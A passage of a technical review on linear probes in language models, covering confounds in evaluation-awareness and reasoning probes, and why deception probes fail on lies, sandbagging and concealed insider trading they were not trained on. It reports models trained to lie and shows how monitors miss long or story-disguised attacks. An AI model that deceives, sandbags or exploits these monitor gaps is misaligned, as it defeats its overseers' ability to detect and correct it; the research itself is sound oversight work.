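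Holding out a dataset exposes a shortcut but does not stop a probe from learning it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) makes this point about probes that predict the language level of students' essays. Exams often assign a topic to each level, so a probe can use the topic to predict the level. A probe trained on eight collections of essays and tested on a ninth will still learn this shortcut, but it will score worse on the ninth.

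### Choosing a layer on the test set

A researcher who fits a probe at each of 40 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer. Suppose the test has 100 items and every probe is guessing, with a true accuracy of 0.50. Each measured accuracy then varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If 40 chance-level probes have scores with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected best score is 0.50 + 2.16 × 0.05, or about 0.61.

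Neighboring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the true figure is lower. In a reanalysis of 15 models, Noël estimated that a model's layers behaved like 4 to 44.5 independent layers, depending on the model. With 4 independent layers, the expected best score in the example would be 0.55. Increasing the test set to 1,000 items would also lower the score, to 0.53 with 40 independent layers.

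Noël studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that a prompt is a test and not a request from a real user. Researchers measure it by fitting a mass-mean direction to prompts that announce an evaluation and ordinary prompts, then reporting how well that direction separates other prompts at the best layer. Noël ran a version of the shuffled-label test, randomly swapping which member of each training pair counted as positive. For four models in one published study, the resulting directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values, depending on the model and the prompt format.

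Correcting for the choice of layer does not always overturn a result. The 15 models came from a study by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who reported that larger models score higher on evaluation awareness. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that picking the best layer would produce by chance, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Claims about which layer is best are less robust. In the other study, resampling the test items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%.

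To avoid choosing the layer on test data, researchers usually choose it by cross-validation within the training data or on a separate validation set, then score the test set once. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers. It used one dataset to pick the best layer for each of the six, then tested the six selected probes on other data.

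### Three reasoning types from three benchmarks

Logicians distinguish deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, from induction, which generalizes from examples, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, represents them differently. They took 250 tasks for each type, using a different benchmark each time:

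- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, with four answer options
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction, also with four options
- αNLI for abduction, with two options

At layer 32, a linear probe named the reasoning type with 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. Picking the best layer cannot explain a perfect score on 750 tasks. But a probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels divide the tasks identically. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the tasks with four options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue. (They also report that option count alone gives 33.3% accuracy. That is puzzling, since anyone who knows the number of options can label every αNLI task correctly and guess right on half of the others, for about 67%.)

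As their main control, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the activation. New probes fitted to the residuals had an accuracy of about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

That claim is too strong, because the method almost guarantees the result. Regressing out the benchmark subtracts roughly each benchmark's average activation from the activations of its tasks. Every benchmark has a single reasoning label, so afterwards all three reasoning types have nearly the same average activation. When the averages are equal, the best-fitting weights for logistic regression are all zero. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance even if Qwen represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues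 acknowledge that this control may remove real signal, and leave for future work a milder version that subtracts only the effects of option count and length.

So neither the original 100% nor the drop to 33.5% is evidence of whether the model separates reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. Chance would give 33.3%, but the extra matches could also come from vocabulary that differs between the benchmarks. Testing the claim would take tasks that differ in reasoning type but come from one benchmark, or that share the same subject matter and layout.

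### Tests that look like tests

Probes for evaluation awareness have the same problem, since researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and chat messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with four groups of prompts:

- benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning, as evaluation prompts in casual form
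- chat messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations
- chat messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions

The standard probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the original chat messages, and a second probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

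| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

At every layer for which Devbunova reports results, the standard probe classified nearly all the rewritten messages as evaluation. Devbunova ruled out several simpler explanations. The benchmark questions were originally more than twice as long as the chat messages, so Devbunova sampled chat messages to match their lengths. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. DeepSeek had sometimes filled in answers to its own questions. Removing those answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had made the format effect look smaller than it was.

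The 0.0% for dialogue lines is weaker evidence, because a probe that did detect evaluation awareness might classify these lines the same way. The first line of a dialogue may not indicate a test, and Devbunova calls this group an approximation.

Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn evaluation awareness once format no longer predicts the label, and does not claim that such awareness is absent. But source still predicts the label perfectly, because both evaluation groups come from academic datasets and both deployment groups come from ShareGPT. The random 80/20 split put all of these sources in the training data. The second probe could therefore be recognizing ShareGPT's subject matter, which may remain after the rewriting. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. The model may not recognize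 those prompts as tests, but the result does not support the idea that the probe detects evaluation in general.

Noël found a similar confound in the 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness use for scoring. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" in one group and "write" in the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used this dataset to choose its best probes. It compared them with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens, but length alone has an AUROC of only 0.595 here, so a length baseline would have missed most of the confound.

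### Properties of words in BERT

In the third case, the controls altered the labels. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent abstraction, for instance that a Labradoodle is a dog. One of their methods was property inference, which predicts a word's properties from its vector. They took the vectors from the layer-0 embeddings of BERT, an older language model, and the properties from feature norms, which are datasets in which people list or rate the properties of things. The McRae norms, for example, list "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" among the properties of a raven.

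*Prediction is not Explanation*, an earlier paper from the same group (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. The group fitted a linear map from vectors to properties with ten-fold cross-validation. For two of the norms, they compared the map's ten highest-ranked properties for each word with the ones people had listed (F1@10). For the Binder norms, which have ratings instead of lists, they used the rank correlation ρ. They then repeated the procedure with altered properties.

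| What the map predicts | McRae (F1@10) | Buchanan (F1@10) | Binder (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, but random categories | 0.23 | – | – |
| Shuffled properties | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real properties, predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The last row shows that scores could not go much higher. In the McRae norms, 67% of properties belong to a single word. When that word is in the test set, no training word has the property, so no probe could learn it. A score of 0.25 therefore looks poor but is close to the maximum for this method.

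In all three norms, the real properties score more than twice as high as the shuffled ones, although *LLMs Explain't* describes the scores as nearly equal. This gap suggests that BERT's vectors do contain information about what words mean. The test with random categories is also less damaging than it looks, because Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the categories. A raven might become a "fruit" or a "building" but keep its other properties. Words in these norms have 13.4 properties on average, so most of the score did not depend on the change. A separate score for the categories would have been more informative.

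The word-length result is harder to dismiss. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property, and the map predicted the differences about as well as the real ratings. They attribute this to the rank correlation, which can be misleading when many values are tied. On a measure of whether each word keeps its nearest neighbors, the real ratings scored 0.56, word length 0.30 and shuffled ratings 0.19.

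Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the vectors reflect which words are similar, and that the method cannot show whether they encode particular properties. If BERT places ravens near other birds, the map can predict feathers for a raven without any information about feathers. A better test would use items from a single category, for example by predicting which birds can fly.

### When a control removes the property

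Defenders of a probe can object, often correctly, that a control removed part of what the probe was supposed to detect. For example, deductive problems may need longer answers, so subtracting the effect of response length also subtracts some of the difference between reasoning types. Similarly, four lettered options are good evidence that a prompt is a test, and a model that was aware of evaluations would use that evidence. One could even argue that DeepSeek created a test question when it rewrote a user's question as multiple choice, so the probe classified the item correctly and the item was mislabeled.

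No statistical adjustment can settle such a dispute if the property and the confound always occur together, so the researcher needs texts in which one occurs without the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 matched pairs, in which the same task appears once as a user's request and once as part of a test. The two versions have a similar style and length, and the probe's test data come from four other datasets. This approach subtracts nothing from the activations, so a real signal remains intact. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies the same idea to truth, with training data in which true statements are not systematically more probable or more compliant with instructions.

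Matched pairs also have a weakness, because the two versions differ only in the words that announce the test. Noël measured how much those words matter by combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of presenting an ordinary request, always around identical tasks. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For different pairs of framings, the average was 0.37. The choice of framing also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framing.

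The variation comes from the framings, so adding more tasks would not help. A researcher needs several framings and should hold out some of them entirely, as with templates. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

Rewriting prompts can also introduce cues to the label. In Devbunova's data, DeepSeek rewrote only the deployment prompts, so the probe trained on all four groups could have used DeepSeek's style to identify the label. Having the same model rewrite both classes into both formats would remove that cue. People who don't know the original labels could then judge whether each rewritten prompt still reads as a request or has become a test.

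## Truth and deception probes on data they were not fitted to

A deception monitor will have to detect lies that nobody collected in advance, so researchers have tested deception probes on many kinds of data not used in training. Most of these tests start with the same method.

### Contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reuse the method and describe it in detail. The researcher takes a simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, and inserts it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher then trains a logistic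 regression on the activations to predict which instruction the model received. Both replies contain the same words, so the probe can't use the wording of the reply to predict the label. The researcher also drops the last five tokens of each reply, so that the sentence stops before it becomes true or false, as in "The blue whale is the".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written itself, in situations very unlike the probe's training data. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities). The AUROC on these test sets was between 0.96 and 0.999, which is strong given that both the topic and the format were new.

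The probe also had weaknesses from the start. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and combining token scores into one score per reply caused further errors. Parrack and colleagues (2025) later found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

### The instruction and the lie

The training label records whether the instruction was deceptive, which is not the same as whether the reply is a lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the two agree when the model writes its own replies. If the model lies at rate d_honest under the honest instruction and at rate d_deceptive under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, then

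agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Suppose a model never lies under the honest instruction but gives the correct answer 35% of the time under the deceptive one. If each instruction produces half of the replies, labeling replies by instruction and labeling them by whether they are lies give the same result for ½ (1 + 0.65), or 82.5%, of them. A probe that predicts one label almost perfectly must therefore make many mistakes on the other.

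In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Between 29% and 41% of the replies to deceptive instructions may have contained no lie, because the model answered correctly anyway. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated honest replies from successful lies with an AUROC of 1.000, and from these failed lies with an AUROC of 0.998, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive. That could still be useful in a monitor if the instruction puts the model into a state that also occurs when it deceives without being told to. But the probe might also be picking up traces of the prompt's wording.

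Lies a model tells without being instructed to are a better test than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on replies from Llama-3.3-70B. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test set came without an instruction to deceive. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely separated the spontaneous ones. This failure is hard to see in the overall score, because a detector that was perfect on the instructed lies and guessed on the other 4.2% would still have an AUROC of 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5, or about 0.98.

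### Different kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues ran the standard probe recipe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to be convincing, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know.

To find out which design choices affect a probe's performance, they fitted 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and each of the other three accounted for at most 3%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, forgery and white lies. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset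 raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is partly an artifact of choosing the best probe on the test data, so Natarajan and colleagues call it an upper limit. But the probe that came first on one half of a dataset also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance, so the choice wasn't mostly luck. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types, and the probe written for that type was among the best three in 8 cases, against 3 expected by chance. Matching therefore helps, but it requires knowing which kind of lie to expect. Even the best match for the MASK data reached only 0.697.

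In one example from MASK, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags this as deceptive, perhaps because the answer departs from what the role calls for.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets contain true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. Two more contain unusual lies:

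- In the sycophancy set, the model first answers a science question, then abandons its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers another.
- In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements. A true statement breaks the expectation, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as the lies.

Within each dataset, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes fitted to any of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of unusual lies. In the other direction, a probe fitted to the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

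Both failures depend partly on the labels. A model that switches its answer to agree with a self-described expert may now represent that answer as true, in which case a probe that detects no lie is correct. A probe that tracked literal truth would learn reversed labels from the expectation-inverted set and so rank ordinary statements in reverse, which could produce a score as low as 0.28.

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that accounts for nearly all the differences in transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

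cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

The ordinary cosine similarity leaves out Σ, so it weights every dimension equally. Here the activations varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and a probe's weights along the rest have almost no effect on its scores. Suppose w_A = (1, 5), w_B = (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes the probes look like opposites. With Σ included, the cosine is 3.75/4.25, or 0.88.

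Across pairs of datasets, the version with Σ predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The high R² is partly expected, because the formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe fitted to the target dataset ranks that data almost perfectly, any probe with correlated scores will also do well there. The measure can't be used to predict transfer to a new kind of lie without labeled examples of that kind, because they are needed to compute w_B.

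### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu built a game in which the answer a situation calls for can differ from the truth. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| Speaker | Truth (the secret bit) | Action (the answer the task prescribes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
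| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who fits a truth probe only to honest conversations uses only the conversations with allies. The truth and action labels are identical there, so a truth probe and an action probe are fitted to the same data and end up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on more conversations with allies can't show whether the probe tracks truth or action.

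With rivals, the two names imply opposite scores. Take any pair of rival trials, one with bit 1 and one with bit 0. For truth, the trial with bit 1 should get the higher score, and for action it should get the lower one. Every pair is correct under exactly one of the two labels, with ties split evenly, and therefore

AUROC for truth + AUROC for action = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards in the game until it lied to rivals on every trial. The model answered in letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not score well just by detecting the letter the model was about to output. At the final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Because the model always lied on those trials, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the model's action. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with truth as the label, scored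 1.000 on the same rival trials.

It would be natural to take the 0.006 as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But activations that contained nothing about the bit would give an AUROC near 0.5, not near 0. A score far below 0.5 therefore shows that the probe reads something that runs against truth in the test data. It doesn't show what that is: in this game it could be the prescribed answer or the model's own answer, which coincide whenever the model plays perfectly. (A score slightly below 0.5 may show nothing except sampling error.)

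Reversing the probe would not repair it, because it would then be right about rivals and wrong about allies, and a monitor usually doesn't know which it is dealing with. Truth equals the action for allies and the opposite of the action for rivals. No weighted sum of action and speaker can reproduce that pattern, so the probe fitted to both roles must rely on something else. The final layer therefore still carries information about the bit besides the prescribed answer.

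That information may just be copied from the prompt, which states the bit outright. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both roles was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer, so it wasn't reading a simple copy. But no model in that version reliably lied to rivals. In the main comparison, the successful probe was also fitted to about twice as many examples, including labeled lies. A developer may have no labeled lies for a model that nobody has caught lying.

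The identity does not determine which label a given probe will follow. On two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer, the probes fitted to ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu claims that a score below chance is no evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth, but does not claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have published.

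Jayabahu found another way that comparisons between conditions can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B received 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. With a new probe for each version, the AUROC for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the representation of truth. A single probe, fitted under a reference instruction and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Most of the apparent change came from refitting. A fixed probe can also fail. When Jayabahu moved one from the stated bit to the inferred bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. It therefore makes sense to report results from both fixed and refitted probes.

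### No general direction, or narrow training data

All these failures may occur because models have no general direction for truth or deception, only separate ones for different kinds of lie. Or such a direction may exist, but the probes' training data were too narrow to isolate it.

Kumar argues for the former. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted to instructed lies about facts scored 0.460 on role-played lies and 0.147 on MASK, and refitting at the layer best suited to the target slightly lowered the average transfer score. But Ying and colleagues point out that a failed transfer only shows that the fitted direction isn't general. Unrelated directions would give a score of about 0.5, whereas 0.147 is what one would expect if some shared feature had the opposite relation to the label in the two datasets.

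Kumar also fitted probes to the single principal component along which the activations vary most. These scored only 0.61 to 0.80, and Kumar concludes that deception is not a single direction. That doesn't follow, because the ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, its weight vector w, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The low scores mean only that the direction with the most variance is not the best one for detecting deception.

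Ying and colleagues found evidence for a general direction by fitting one probe to all their datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as a probe fitted to that dataset alone, including on the two sets of unusual lies. One direction can therefore work for all of these datasets, and the strong claim that this is impossible is wrong for them. But the five-fold cross-validation they used put examples from every dataset into training. The joint probe could be a sum of several narrow directions, one for each kind of lie, and might be useless on a kind of lie not used in training.

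Ying and colleagues also found narrow directions. They removed the general directions, and those shared by several datasets, from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. Each new probe was accurate on the dataset it was fitted to and near chance on the others. The "spectrum" in their title refers to general and narrow directions existing together. A probe fitted to one dataset may mix the two.

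*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on whole datasets left out of the fitting. It used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted to all the other datasets together had an average AUROC of 0.915 on the one left out. This is good evidence that broader training helps on unfamiliar lies, but the average excludes the hardest dataset, in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's standard instruction-pair probe scored 0.12 on that dataset.

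A high score on the hardest dataset would not mean much either. Nearly all the lies there are denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." They had built a direction by inserting that denial (and a close variant) after questions the model could answer and questions nobody can answer. The direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. This probe targets one kind of lie, which its designers had to know in advance.

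*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data. Three language models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and many of the probes failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. The study counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as an ordinary assistant, though one could object that an actor isn't lying. In three further test sets, truth conflicts with the probability of the text, the character's private belief, or compliance with an instruction. For example, the instruction in the third set might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true, and "[11]", which has the requested format.

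Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these three tests, but a new linear probe passed them all. Its training data combined elementary facts with examples in which the correct answer conflicts with an instruction, the same remedy Jayabahu used against aliasing. The same team designed the tests and the training data, so the new probe still needs to be evaluated on tests designed by others. Still, the result suggests that even a large training set can be too narrow if truth always coincides with something else in it.

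Kumar's test of writing styles is weaker evidence than it appears, because it changed the layer the probe read as well as the training data. Asking the 27-billion-parameter model to write in the style of, say, Shakespeare or a small child reduced the probe to chance, with an average score of 0.485 on four of the styles. Kumar then added examples in four other styles to the training data, and the average on the first four rose to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely due to the training data. But the second experiment read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe already scored 0.921 without the added styles. About seven-eighths of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer.

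Even narrow data may contain a direction that transfers. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted probes for Llama-3.1-8B only to role-played deception. The AUROC was 0.706 on a dataset about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then restricted the probe to about 15 of 100 principal components of the training activations, choosing the components by checking performance on labeled target data. The scores rose to about 0.93 and 0.83, although the weights still came only from role-play.

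This sets an upper limit, since a real monitor would have no labeled target data to guide the choice. Instead of using labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. Using only the 19 best-rated components gave 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging, which closes 78% and 25% of the gap, respectively. The same data contained a better direction than the one the fitting procedure found, though the numbers may not hold elsewhere because they tested only one model and one training set.

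The evidence favors narrow training data over a missing direction as the explanation for why probes fail on new data, at least for the kinds of lie researchers have assembled so far. This is of limited help to someone building a monitor, because nobody can list every kind of lie in advance.

### Long prompts and thresholds: the Gemini probes

A probe with a good direction can also fail under distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect misuse by the user rather than deception by the model, but they face the same difficulties on a larger scale. Most of the training prompts were short, while real prompts can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

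| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Probe that takes the maximum over tokens (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
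| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores +5 and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but −0.999 in one of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code. An attention probe, which takes an average with weights that depend on the activations, had much the same problem.

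Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. If one token in a million gets a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so about 59% of the time. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Without any training on long prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

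No method was best on every kind of data, so the winner of an evaluation with only one kind of shift would have depended on which kind it used. Attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories got past the selected probe 42.5% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues also had to set a threshold before seeing the test data. They chose it using validation data that deliberately differed from the test data, and gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

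Deception probes with high AUROCs can do poorly when the threshold allows few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, and none caught half of the lies on any of the four models. They also moved the standard probe from layer 20 to the middle of Llama-3.3-70B, where it ranked false denials of knowledge well. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it caught none of those denials.

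## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A monitor only has to raise an alarm at the right times, so it can do its job even if the model never uses what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Linear probes detect the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99 without revealing how the trigger works. But someone who wants to explain or change a model's behavior needs to know whether later layers depend on the information the probe reads, and only an intervention can test that.

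Each layer reads the residual stream through its own weight matrices, which respond to some directions and not others, so information in the stream can go unused. A probe learns its own weights, so it can find information along a direction that no later matrix responds to. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such information epiphenomenal. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a likely case, in which the audience's level of expertise could be decoded almost perfectly but steering along its direction had no effect.

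### Removing, adding and swapping

Let h be an activation and v the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The product h·v then measures how far the activation extends along v. There are three common interventions:

- remove the direction: h′ = h − (h·v)v
- add it with strength α, which is called steering: h′ = h + αv
- swap its value from prompt A into prompt B: h_B′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

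Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), so that h·v = 2. Removing the direction gives (0.8, −0.6), whose product with v is 0. Adding v with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), whose product with v is 3. If the product in another prompt is −1, swapping in that value gives (0.2, −1.4). The researcher puts the altered activation back, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original.

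Removing the direction v from the activation h, which sets h·v to 0, tests whether the behavior needs that direction. If the behavior survives, it didn't need v, but the model may hold the same information along another direction. If the behavior deteriorates, it may have depended on something along v, or the damage may come from 0 being an abnormal value. For example, if h·v normally lies between 8 and 12, a 0 is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Setting h·v to its average instead avoids this problem.

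Steering tests whether pushing the activation along v is sufficient to produce the behavior. It doesn't show that the model produces the behavior this way without steering, and a large α can move the activation far outside its normal range.

Swapping also tests sufficiency, but with a value that occurs naturally. If A has the property and B doesn't, and the swap shifts B's output toward A's, then the component along v is enough to cause at least part of the difference. The result holds only for the layer and token position where the researcher made the swap.

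Erasure and steering tests can give conflicting results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a direction linked to a type of failure on medical questions lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along it did not correct the errors. The paper's explanation is that about 88% of the signal overlaps with computation the model needs for the task, so erasing the direction would damage the model and adding to it would disturb other things. The drop in accuracy shows that the model needs something along this direction, but that may not be the property the probe was trained to read.

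### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction often does not fully remove a property, because a new probe may find it along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until linear probes fail. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this method with a test of behavior and called the result amnesic probing. They removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it, which supported earlier critics' warning that decodability does not imply use.

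Erasing a property can leave a nonlinear trace that the model could still use, so unchanged performance is weak evidence that the model ignores the property. Erasure can also remove other information, so researchers need controls before attributing a drop in performance to the loss of the property.

Even if a direction affects behavior, the parts of it that the probe weighs most may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B whose direction was known to influence the model's answers. The model's task was to judge statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by the feature's value f_i, so the probe's reading splits up in the same way:

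w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by |w·d_i|, the weight the probe gives each feature, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature shifts the model between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

They then removed sets of 16 features. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13.0% of the answers, removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6.1%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. But the probe's reading shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

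Part of this is expected because Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Still, a probe's largest weights are a poor guide here to which features affect the model's answers. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model more honest. Of the 90 answers that flipped, 86 went from "True" to "False", regardless of the correct answer.

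### Controls for an intervention

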